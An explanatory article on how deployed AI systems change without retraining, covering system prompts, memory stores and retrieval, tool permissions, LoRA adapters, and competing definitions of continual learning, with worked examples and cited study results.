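# How deployed AI systems are updated in layers: memory, adapters and tool policies that change faster than the core model

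## What can change in a deployed AI system without retraining the model?

A deployed AI system is an AI model in service, together with everything around it that shapes its answers: the operator's instructions, information saved from earlier sessions, any extra weights attached to the model, and the rules about which tools it may use. The model consists of core weights, the numbers that training produced, which normally stay fixed, often for months, until the developer releases a new version. The other parts are fast layers, which someone can change without replacing the core weights. A fast layer can change within a day, sometimes within a single conversation. A user can therefore see different behaviour on Monday and Friday although nobody trained a new model in between.

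### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer at a payments company asks a coding assistant to write a test for the refund function and run it. The assistant combines parts of two real products, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types.

The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools and manages its sessions. The harness also assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. The operator (the company running the product) places standing instructions, called the system prompt, near the top of the context, before the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic revises it periodically. The page lists several dated entries for some models, so a single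 model has run under several sets of instructions. The revisions do not apply to customers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface.

Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, so information carries over only through a memory store, which is a database or set of files outside the model. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold coding standards and project rules, and the model writes auto memory, which records corrections and discoveries from earlier sessions. If a programmer asks for pnpm instead of npm (two tools for installing JavaScript packages), the model saves that preference in a text file. The harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, and the model opens the more detailed files when a task needs them. This is a simple form of retrieval,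 which means finding the entries in a store that are relevant to the current task and copying them into the context.

To run the test, the model has to issue a command, which is subject to the tool policy. This policy consists of the instructions, settings and permissions that decide which tools an agent may use, when and how. Some of it is only advice, such as a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids pushing code to the main branch. The model receives that line as text in its context like any other, and Anthropic warns that the model may not comply and may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting lines. A deny rule in the settings file takes a minute to edit, as the CLAUDE.md line does, but it is much firmer because the harness blocks the command whatever the model outputs.

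The context then passes through the weights. In some assistants these include an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains separately and adds to a fixed model to change its behaviour. GitHub (2024) opened a limited beta in which corporate customers could adapt Copilot to their own code. Copilot's chat feature already used retrieval, but retrieval was too slow for completing code as someone types, so GitHub used adapters instead. It trained each one with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that takes little compute, kept it private to the customer, and checked that it outperformed the unmodified model before switching it on. Canorea, writing for the consultancy Plain Concepts, says creating one of these custom models takes several hours.

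Answering the request doesn't change the core weights beneath the adapter. The model writes the test and the harness runs it, but it fails because it needs a local database. The programmer explains this and asks the assistant to remember it, so the model saves a note that will be in tomorrow's context. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes an agent as weights plus context, and points out that two copies of one model can behave like entirely different agents if their contexts differ. The system version is the exact combination of weights, adapter, prompt, tool policy and memory behind an answer, so saving the note creates a new version.

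### The layers compared

A model's core weights can change between major releases. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor adjusts all the weights of its coding model based on users' reactions and ships a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as often as every five hours. A new version may also use the same base model as the previous one. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open-source checkpoint, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but changed the subsequent training for Composer 2.5.

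For text layers and settings, the entries below describe Claude and its apps. For adapters, they describe Copilot's 2024 beta, and for core weights, they describe general practice and Cursor.

| Layer | What it holds | Who can change it | How often, in documented cases | Users one change reaches | Can a person read the change? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Operator | Periodically; several dated versions for some models | Everyone on the app | Yes, though Anthropic publishes only one of the versions in use | Restore the earlier text |
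| Memory store: instruction files | Project rules, commands, conventions | User, team or the organisation's administrators | Whenever someone edits them | One user, a team or a whole organisation | Yes | Edit the file or restore an old copy |
| Memory store: the agent's notes | Build commands, debugging lessons, preferences | The agent; the user can edit them | During sessions, but not in every session | One user, on one machine and project | Yes | Edit or delete the note |
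| Retrieval rules | Which entries enter the context, and when | Harness developer; users, by tying rules to file paths | Whenever someone edits them | One user up to everyone on the product | Yes for users' own rules | Restore the earlier rule |
| Tool policy | Permissions, blocked commands, automatic checks | User or the organisation's administrators | Whenever someone edits it | One user up to every managed machine in an organisation | Yes | Restore the earlier settings |
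| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | The customer orders the training; the vendor runs it | On request; several hours to create | The customer's Copilot Enterprise users | No; its effects show only in tests | Detach it and run the core model alone |
| Core weights | The numbers that define the main model | Model developer | With each release, often months apart; up to every five hours at Cursor | Everyone the model serves | No; its effects show only in tests | Put an earlier checkpoint back in service |

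A fast change can still affect many people. Editing one sentence in the system prompt can reach every user of an app, as many people as a new model would, while a note in the agent's memory reaches one person.

Undoing a change is also harder than the last column suggests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls external memory inspectable and "in principle" reversible, but deleting a mistaken note does not fix the code that the assistant has already written based on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is hard to establish what that experience affects, and much harder to trace or delete a single record than in an external store. The developer can return to an old checkpoint, but this also discards everything useful that the model has learned since.

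*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares three places to store knowledge: the weights, external memory and the context. Weights take the most resources to update but give the most stable recall. External memory takes few resources to write and is easy to read, but the system has to retrieve an entry before using it. The context is the quickest to access but the least durable, because it has a fixed maximum length and the model's attention is spread more thinly as the text grows.

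### Why developers keep the schedules apart

The most obvious reason to avoid retraining is that it is expensive. Changing the weights requires training data, a training run and then evaluation. Letta, which sells an alternative, argues that nobody can repeat this process each time an agent needs to learn something new. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), by researchers with no product to sell, also describes updates outside the weights as inexpensive and notes that they take effect immediately. Training shared weights on the conversations of millions of users also risks leaking one customer's information to another, and training a separate full model for each customer is seldom practical.

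Updating the core model also involves a delay before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model ensures that evaluators test the same model that people use. But a model whose training ended in January has no information about a software library released in March. A memory file can record the library the day it comes out because the update skips this cycle, including the evaluation.

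The third reason is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old abilities when a neural network trains on something new. The network uses the same set of weights for every task. Suppose it has learned tasks 1 to k − 1 and now trains on task k. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the error on task k, written Lₖ. The developer wants to keep the total L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ low, but usually lacks some or all of the data for the earlier tasks. Without that data, training doesn't penalize a step that lowers Lₖ but raises L₁.

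Training a model on new material can make it worse at old tasks, an effect that researchers demonstrated in 1989 and that also occurs in large language models. Hou and colleagues report work by Luo and others on models of one to seven billion parameters, whose domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as instruction training continued. The larger models in that range lost more. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model of half a billion parameters on medical exam questions, then tested its general text prediction and trivia knowledge. Retraining all the weights produced clear drift on both measures, and so did training a LoRA adapter. Sparse memory finetuning, which updates only the few rows of an added memory layer that the current examples use most, kept both measures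 within about one point of the original model. However, it gained only 2.5 percentage points on the medical questions, less than the other two methods. The model is tiny by current standards, so the figures will not carry over to a commercial assistant. Still, the LoRA result shows that an adapter can make a system worse at old tasks while it is attached, even though it leaves the core weights unchanged.

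Some forgetting is temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a small model learned two sets of facts and then trained only on new facts. In one arrangement, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The training had shifted the model's internal representations of the old facts as a group, which made the facts hard to recall but did not erase them. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall declined slowly and steadily, without a collapse or recovery. A developer who tests only once, soon after an update, could mistake a temporary collapse for permanent damage.

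Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or by giving each new task its own parameters. The first method has a long history in psychology. *A complementary systems account of word learning* explains that this type of network can learn a new association without disrupting old ones only if it sees the new one many times, interleaved with the old ones. Because this is slow, a system that needs a fact today has to store it outside the weights in the meantime.

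### Where the idea comes from

The idea of pairing fast and slow learning predates language models. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed giving each connection in a network a fast weight alongside its slow one. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) built a version in which slow weights hold long-term knowledge and a matrix of fast weights A changes at every time step t by the rule A(t) = λA(t−1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ. Here h is the network's current internal state, η sets how strongly that state affects A, and λ, which was 0.95 in most of their experiments, makes the effect of earlier states fade. The theory of complementary learning systems in neuroscience is similar. It holds that the hippocampus quickly records separate episodes while the neocortex slowly extracts what many of them have in common. This division is probably too neat, since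 *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites findings that people also pick up general structure within minutes. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the design of the model itself. They describe the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, as combining two extremes: attention, which responds afresh to every input, and feed-forward layers, which never change after training. They compare the result to a form of amnesia in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Their alternative has blocks of weights that update at a range of frequencies, so that the fast ones can adapt while the slow ones retain what was learned earlier. Today's products get a similar range of update speeds more crudely, by adding text files and extra weights to a core model that mostly stays fixed.

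### Does a memory file count as continual learning?

In its broad sense, continual learning is a persistent update to a system, in its weights or outside them, from what it meets during deployment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents on professional work, gives a formula that covers both cases:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system retains outside them, e for the experience available at step n, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. When the coding assistant saved its note about the database, θ stayed the same and s changed. That is enough to qualify. Persistence is what matters, and Hou and colleagues use it to exclude techniques that spend extra computation on a single answer and leave the system as it was.

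The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines continual learning differently, as a change to the weights themselves, so looking up a saved fact does not count as learning. This is close to the classical meaning in neural-network research, where a network trains on a sequence of tasks and stores what it retains in its weights. By that standard, *Continual Learning Exam* does not test continual learning, because all 17 of its system configurations ran with frozen weights. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another boundary, including weights and internal states that update while a model is in use but excluding the external memory of agents.

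Other definitions require the system to improve. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the problem as increasing competence over time, whether or not the weights change. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) covers only systems with fixed weights, and requires an update to add new behaviour while preserving behaviour that was already reliable. A memory file full of outdated notes is a persistent update, but it meets neither definition. The requirement to preserve reliable behaviour also implies that changes outside the weights can cause regressions, which are tasks the system does worse after an update than before it.

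Much of the disagreement over whether deployed AI systems already learn comes down to these definitions. When the Oxford group wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, it meant learning in weights. Claude Code's auto memory, which is on by default, is continual learning in the broad sense. The group chose the narrower definition because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights, whereas an operator can delete a harmful document from a store. But the narrow definition leaves out changes to the system prompt, saved notes and tool settings, any of which could explain why a programmer's assistant behaved differently on Friday than on Monday.

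## How does a system learn through memory and retrieval while its weights stay fixed?

The day after the coding assistant saves its note about the local database, it starts the database before running the tests. Its weights are the same, and only the text the model reads has changed.

In symbols, the model's behaviour is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability:

π_θ(action | situation, retrieved memory)

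Training changes the core weights, θ, while a memory system changes the last term. Suppose that, with the same θ, the assistant starts the database first in 10% of attempts without the note and in 90% with it.

The note only helps if it reaches the context. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes and revises its own skill files, puts retrieval into the formula:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_θ(a | s, c)

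M is the memory store and c is one entry in it. μ is the probability that the system retrieves c in situation s, and p_θ is the probability that the fixed model takes action a after reading c. If the search finds the database note 80% of the time and otherwise returns nothing useful, the assistant starts the database in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of attempts. A developer can raise that figure by clarifying the note or improving the search.

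### Following one correction through the loop

The scores in this example are invented.

1. The assistant attempts a task. It runs the refund test, which fails.
2. It receives feedback. The programmer explains that refund tests need the local database. Elsewhere the feedback might be a failed automatic check or a customer who rejects the answer.
3. The assistant writes an entry: "Before running refund tests, start the local database."
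4. The system indexes the entry. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, converts the note to (0.8, 0.6). Real lists are far longer.
5. A week later the programmer asks for a test of partial refunds, and the system searches the store. The request becomes (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up gives a similarity score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The system retrieves anything above 0.75, so the note enters the context.
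6. The assistant acts on the note and starts the database first.
7. The assistant or a person keeps, revises or deletes the entry, depending on how it worked out.

Step 5 can easily go wrong. Suppose tests of disputed card payments also need the database, but a request to write such a test is converted to (0, 1). The note then scores only 0.6, so the system doesn't retrieve it, and the assistant repeats a mistake that the programmer has already corrected. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix this case but also let more irrelevant notes into the context.

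Now suppose the team replaces the local database with a shared test server. The note still scores 0.96, because the score measures whether a note is on the right subject, not whether it is still true, so the assistant starts the local database, which nobody uses any more. If the programmer corrects it and the system adds a second note, both notes will score highly next time and the model will read two contradictory instructions. The system has to replace the old note, or at least mark it as out of date.

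Some facts don't belong in memory. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* describes an assistant that talks with an engineering lead and stores a preferred format for summaries and a target date of December 15 for a project called Atlas. The official schedule later moves to November 18. A week after that, the assistant still answers December 15, in the preferred format. Microsoft advises storing the preference and looking up the date in the official system every time.

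For its coding agents, GitHub (2026) attaches evidence to each memory entry. In one example, an agent notices that a version number has to match in three files, and saves that rule with the file name and line number of each copy. Before another agent uses the rule, it opens those lines, and if the code contradicts the entry, it stores a corrected one. When GitHub planted false memories that cited irrelevant or non-existent code, the agents caught them in every test case. In an A/B test, which compares results between groups of users given different versions of a product, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Agents can check these entries because the code is available, but a user's personal preferences have no such evidence behind them, and GitHub leaves it to the model to judge whether they still apply.

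### Does the loop make an agent better at its job?

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested the loop on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, a second language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent must search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules, then use its tools to change the bank's records. It succeeds only if the final records match the correct ones. Leading models had succeeded in about 25% of attempts.

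The agent attempted all 97 tasks in each of four successive rounds. The baseline version used static retrieval, meaning it could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second version received a success or failure signal after each conversation, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Both learning versions then wrote a rule in the form "WHEN the customer does this, THEN take this action" and could search their rules in later rounds. They could save rules only after a conversation had ended, which kept confident mistakes made halfway through from becoming rules.

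| Share of attempts that succeeded | Static retrieval, no memory | Memory, told only pass or fail | Memory, given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not run | 39.7% |

Corrections made Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights, succeed 2.6 times as often. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 gained more in percentage points, so the benefit of memory isn't limited to weak models. With memory, Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without it.

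That last figure overstates the agent's performance, because a task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of four attempts. In the task-by-task results, the agent succeeded only once on 13 of the 22 tasks. It solved three in the first round, before it had received any correction on them.

The results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar work, because the same tasks were repeated in each round. In the first round, when the tasks were new, the version that received corrections solved nine and the baseline solved six, a gap small enough to be chance. Late in that round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but the gains came only in later rounds. By the fourth, the version with corrections solved 23 tasks and the baseline solved seven. The agent therefore learned to stop repeating mistakes on tasks it had seen before, but there is no sign that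 it got better at new ones. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one are of little use in another.

They also argue that the store does more than hold answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. That is fair, but the harness required the agent to copy the correct action into the rule word for word, so the largest gain depended on someone supplying the right answer. The benchmark's feedback was also always correct, and real customers and reviewers are less reliable. The researchers ran each version only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

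Learned rules did not always lead to repeated success either. After succeeding at a task, Mistral Large succeeded at it again 65% of the time with corrections, only slightly more than the 61% with no memory. Sonnet 5 did better, with 83% with corrections and 70% with no memory. Tablan and colleagues think that a rule broad enough to be useful can also be wrongly applied to a situation that only looks similar.

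### Storing cases and skills

A memory entry can hold more than a one-sentence rule. The agent system Memento (2025) stores cases, which are records of earlier experience that the agent retrieves when a similar task comes up. Its successor, Memento-Skills, stores skills. Each skill is a folder containing a description, in a file called SKILL.md, and the prompts and small programs needed to carry it out.

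After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt, picks the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. Because the agent will run whatever the folder contains, the system first tries the new version on a test case and restores the old one if the test fails. If a skill keeps failing after repairs, the system rebuilds it or writes a different one. Revising skills raised accuracy over a static version of the same system by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Skills carried over best to new questions in the same subject areas as the earlier ones. This fits the bank experiment, where work on one task did not help with unrelated ones.

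### How current products keep memory

ChatGPT updates much of its memory in the background. When the memory feature launched in April 2024, it saved short notes during conversations, usually at the user's request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that these notes tended to become outdated. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and updates what ChatGPT has stored about the user. The 2026 version, which builds on this process, changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

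Claude's chat apps used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would instead save topics during the chat, so that if a user mentions a new deadline, Claude takes it into account in the next conversation. Each topic is a short file that users can read, edit or delete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a small number of business customers still have the daily summary.

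Saving notes immediately keeps memory current, but the notes pile up. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, a store gathers duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions. Consolidation addresses this by merging, correcting or removing stored entries. Anthropic has a tool for this, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* reported on May 6, 2026. A developer starts the job, which takes one memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions as input and runs for between a few minutes and a few hours. It writes a new store and leaves the old one untouched, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one if necessary.

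Claude Code, a coding agent, limits the size of the index to its notes. If the index grows past the part that the harness loads, the harness returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the rest will not be loaded in the next session. The model chooses which notes to open, without using a similarity score. By contrast, the harness loads all of a project's main CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions written by people, but Anthropic recommends keeping it under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less well. Procedures that matter only for some tasks belong in skill files, which the harness loads when a user calls for them or the model judges them relevant. Other coding agents use a similar file called AGENTS.md, which a CLAUDE.md file can import so that Claude Code uses the same instructions.

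GitHub Copilot deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, though using one successfully can restart that period.

Deleting a memory on request is less straightforward. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that asking the code editor's agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only lowers the memory's rating. To remove it permanently, the user has to go to GitHub's settings. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check their files and connected apps. The summary ChatGPT shows them may leave out some of the information it can use.

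### Where memory goes wrong

A large memory store does not fit into the context, so the system has to select which entries to include, and selecting them by similarity alone works badly. *Memento-Skills* gives an invented example in which a customer asks about a refund and the agent retrieves a case about resetting passwords, with a similarity score of 0.91. The system therefore trains a separate small search model to predict which skill will succeed at the task.

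*MIGRO* (2026) presents a memory system designed to outlast any one model, and reports that it performs worse when it retrieves entries by similarity alone. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the system scored 44.8 out of 100 this way, compared with 54.2 for its full method, which also matches exact words, re-ranks the results and adds related records. Questions about how something changed over time often need several records, and some of those records may not resemble the question much.

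Many agents search their memory once, at the start of a task, and the advice they find stops fitting as the task unfolds. *ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent search again at any step and write itself new advice for its current situation. Success improved by up to 13% in relative terms on simulated household tasks and 11% on simulated shopping, compared with agents that searched only at the start. The extra searches and advice require more computation.

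Consolidation can destroy information that someone needs later. *MIGRO* uses the example of a project budget that changes from 17 to 18 to 19 across versions of a plan. If the system keeps only the latest figure, it can answer a question about the current budget, but no model can recover the original figure from the store. Summaries can lose far more. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it and some of the rules for the agent's behavior. Losing a rule is worse than losing a fact, because the agent carries on without any sign that something is missing. This is a good reason to keep the original records after consolidation, as Anthropic's developer tool does with the old store.

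### Can memory move to a new core model?

Letta argues that text memories are "model-agnostic", meaning that an agent can keep using them with another company's model or the next generation, whereas anything learned in weights stays with that model. Companies have started to support such transfers. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, and the Claude apps have an experimental feature for importing memories from other AI services. Copying the files is easier than getting the new model to use them well.

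*MIGRO* tests this directly. The system used a small Qwen model with four billion parameters to build a memory, then gave that memory to other models to answer the LoCoMo questions. For comparison, each of those models also built its own memory from the whole conversation history.

| Receiving model | Score with inherited memory | Score with rebuilt memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 45.2 |
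| Phi | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 32B, after two intermediate upgrades | 62.3 | 61.8 |

The inherited memory was as good as a rebuilt one in all three cases. It also kept working as Mistral added new entries to it, scoring 45.1. A user could still notice a difference, because the original small Qwen model scored 54.1 with its own memory and moving to Mistral lowered the score by almost nine points. Rebuilding the memory would not have recovered those points, because Mistral answered less well with either memory.

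*MIGRO* needs some adjustment for each new model because it passes on stored records as lists of numbers instead of plain text. Without the component that rejoins word fragments, Mistral's score fell to 40.0. Plain text avoids this problem. Mem0, an existing system that stores facts as text, scored 57.2 on Qwen 32B whether it inherited its memory or rebuilt it.

LoCoMo tests only whether a system can recall what people said. The bank experiment tested whether a model can act on another model's lessons. Tablan and colleagues froze the store that each model had built from corrections and gave it to the other model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's rules, compared with 17.0% while building its own. Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules, even though Mistral is much weaker. But on the 49 tasks that Sonnet had solved and Mistral never could alone, Mistral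 succeeded in only 31% of attempts with Sonnet's rules available. The stores also contained corrections for the tasks in the test, which made the transfer easier than it would be on new work.

Tablan and colleagues cite a system called MemCollab, whose developers found that giving one model's memory to another can even make the second score lower than it would with no memory. The notes contained the first model's habits and shortcuts as well as facts about the tasks. Letta's claim therefore holds up well for facts, but less reliably for advice on how to work. A developer who changes the core model should test the old notes with the new model before relying on them.

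Keeping the original records makes the move safer, because the new model can draw its own conclusions from them. For example, the agent in *ADAMEM* can use records that another model produced, but it writes its own advice from them when it acts. The records take up little space, since *MIGRO* needs under two megabytes for a history of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because a full record holds everything the user said, including what they later asked the assistant to forget.

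## How do adapters change a model, and why do they break when the core model is replaced?

An adapter affects every answer the model gives while it is attached, whereas a note in a memory store affects an answer only when the system retrieves it. The adapter also takes up no room in the context. The payments company could train one on its own code, and the assistant would follow the company's conventions without needing a file that lists them. But an adapter fits only one version of one model, so a new core model can break every adapter that customers built for the old one.

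### How low-rank adaptation works

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of numbers. At each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers x, its internal representation of the text, by a matrix W to get a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning, the ordinary way to retrain a model, can change every number in W. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves W frozen and adds a correction:

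W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then A is r by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by r. Their product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. Training changes only A and B. The number r, called the rank, sets the adapter's size, and α is a fixed scaling constant, often 32.

At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together. W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, so the developer trains 0.78% as many values.

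Each row of A measures how strongly one pattern is present in x, and the matching column of B adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that strength. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to at most 16 patterns at each matrix, while full fine-tuning can change the response to all 4,096 dimensions of x.

B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company that studies fine-tuning, calculates how much computing LoRA requires. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA takes 2N² + 6Nr because it never calculates an update for W. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications. It reduces memory use by more, since full fine-tuning stores extra statistics for every weight it trains. *LoRA*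 reports that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

### Swapping adapters on a shared model

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, reports that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights takes up 35 megabytes. Because adapters are this small, a server can keep one core model in memory alongside adapters for many customers. For each request, the server calculates Wx with the shared weights, then adds (α/r)BAx with that customer's adapter. It can process requests from several customers in the same batch. A developer can also assign adapters by task or by session.

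The server never alters W, so removing the adapter leaves Wx, exactly what the original model would have calculated. A developer can instead merge the adapter by calculating W' once and storing it in place of W. Merging removes the extra calculation from each request, but it dedicates that copy of the model to one adapter. It is also harder to undo, because computers round numbers. If a format keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 again gives 0.996. To restore the original reliably, the developer needs a saved copy of W.

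### How much can an adapter learn, and how much does it forget?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. LoRA improved the model less on the new subject but preserved more of its earlier abilities. Later work has qualified both findings.

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using a range of learning rates (the setting that controls the size of each training step). On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning if the developer attached it to all the layers. Attaching it only to the attention layers gave worse results, even with the same number of trained weights. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and in some cases when each training step used a large batch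 of examples. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the old setting will underrate LoRA. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* confirmed both the equal performance and the tenfold difference in learning rate on a Qwen model with four billion weights and little training data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives rewards, needs even less adapter capacity. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt supplies about one bit of information, because the reward is a single number given at the end. One of its mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-parameter model in that run has three million weights, and it performed as well as full fine-tuning.

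Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so models with equal test scores may still behave differently on tasks outside the test.

The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small language model on a series of tasks. LoRA forgot less, but full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, because it had learned more. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that the older comparison used only the learning rate at which the model learned best. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and in its experiments there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten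 less than LoRA. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that LoRA protects an old task only if the network has not yet specialised in it. Once it has, LoRA reuses the specialised units and forgets as much as full fine-tuning.

A developer therefore has to test an adapter for forgetting like any other update, although detaching an unmerged adapter also ends the forgetting.

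### Adapters that train during use

GitHub's custom Copilot models took hours to create. Two systems from 2026 update adapters while an agent is working.

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents agentic test-time training, which gives each episode (one attempt at one task) its own rank-8 adapter. It is meant for agents that start repeating unproductive actions during long tasks, such as a command that has already failed. After every five actions, the system trains the adapter to predict text from the episode, which can be the model's latest reasoning and action, the latest response from the environment, or a summary of progress. Separate processors do the training and swap the new adapter into the server in under 100 milliseconds. The system resets the adapter before the next episode, so this isn't continual learning even in the broad sense.

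If an agent is stuck, each update that trains the model on its own output makes it more likely to repeat whatever got it stuck. The system therefore gives less weight to repeated text. If a three-token phrase has already appeared f times in earlier updates, its tokens get a weight of 1/(1 + f), with a minimum of 0.05. A phrase that has appeared three times counts for a quarter as much as a new one.

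On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a Qwen model with nine billion weights succeeded in 50.7% of attempts without training, 53.1% after training on its own unfiltered output and 55.7% after training on filtered output. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software problems, a larger Qwen model improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. A four-billion-weight model that could hardly do the household tasks stayed below 6% on them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mostly helps a model keep using abilities it already has.

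More frequent updates did not improve results. The nine-billion-weight model reached only 51.0% when trained after every action and 54.5% when trained after every ten. With training, the full set of household tasks took 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6 and required extra processors. Zhoubian and colleagues list drift, instability and a mismatched objective as the main risks of optimising weights during use. The filter reduces drift, but the objective is still mismatched because predicting the text of an episode is different from completing the task.

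The other system, continual learning as a service, keeps one adapter from task to task. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, connect it to an agent through an ordinary chat interface. It works as follows:

1. The server answers with the current adapter, then stores the conversation and its reward in a replay buffer, a temporary collection of up to 512 training examples.
2. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, a second processor starts drawing random batches from it to train the adapter. Each training step takes 5 to 10 seconds, while a conversation takes 30 to 60 seconds.
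3. The server loads the updated adapter and keeps answering requests.
4. The trainer deletes an example after a set number of updates, or sooner if the buffer is full.

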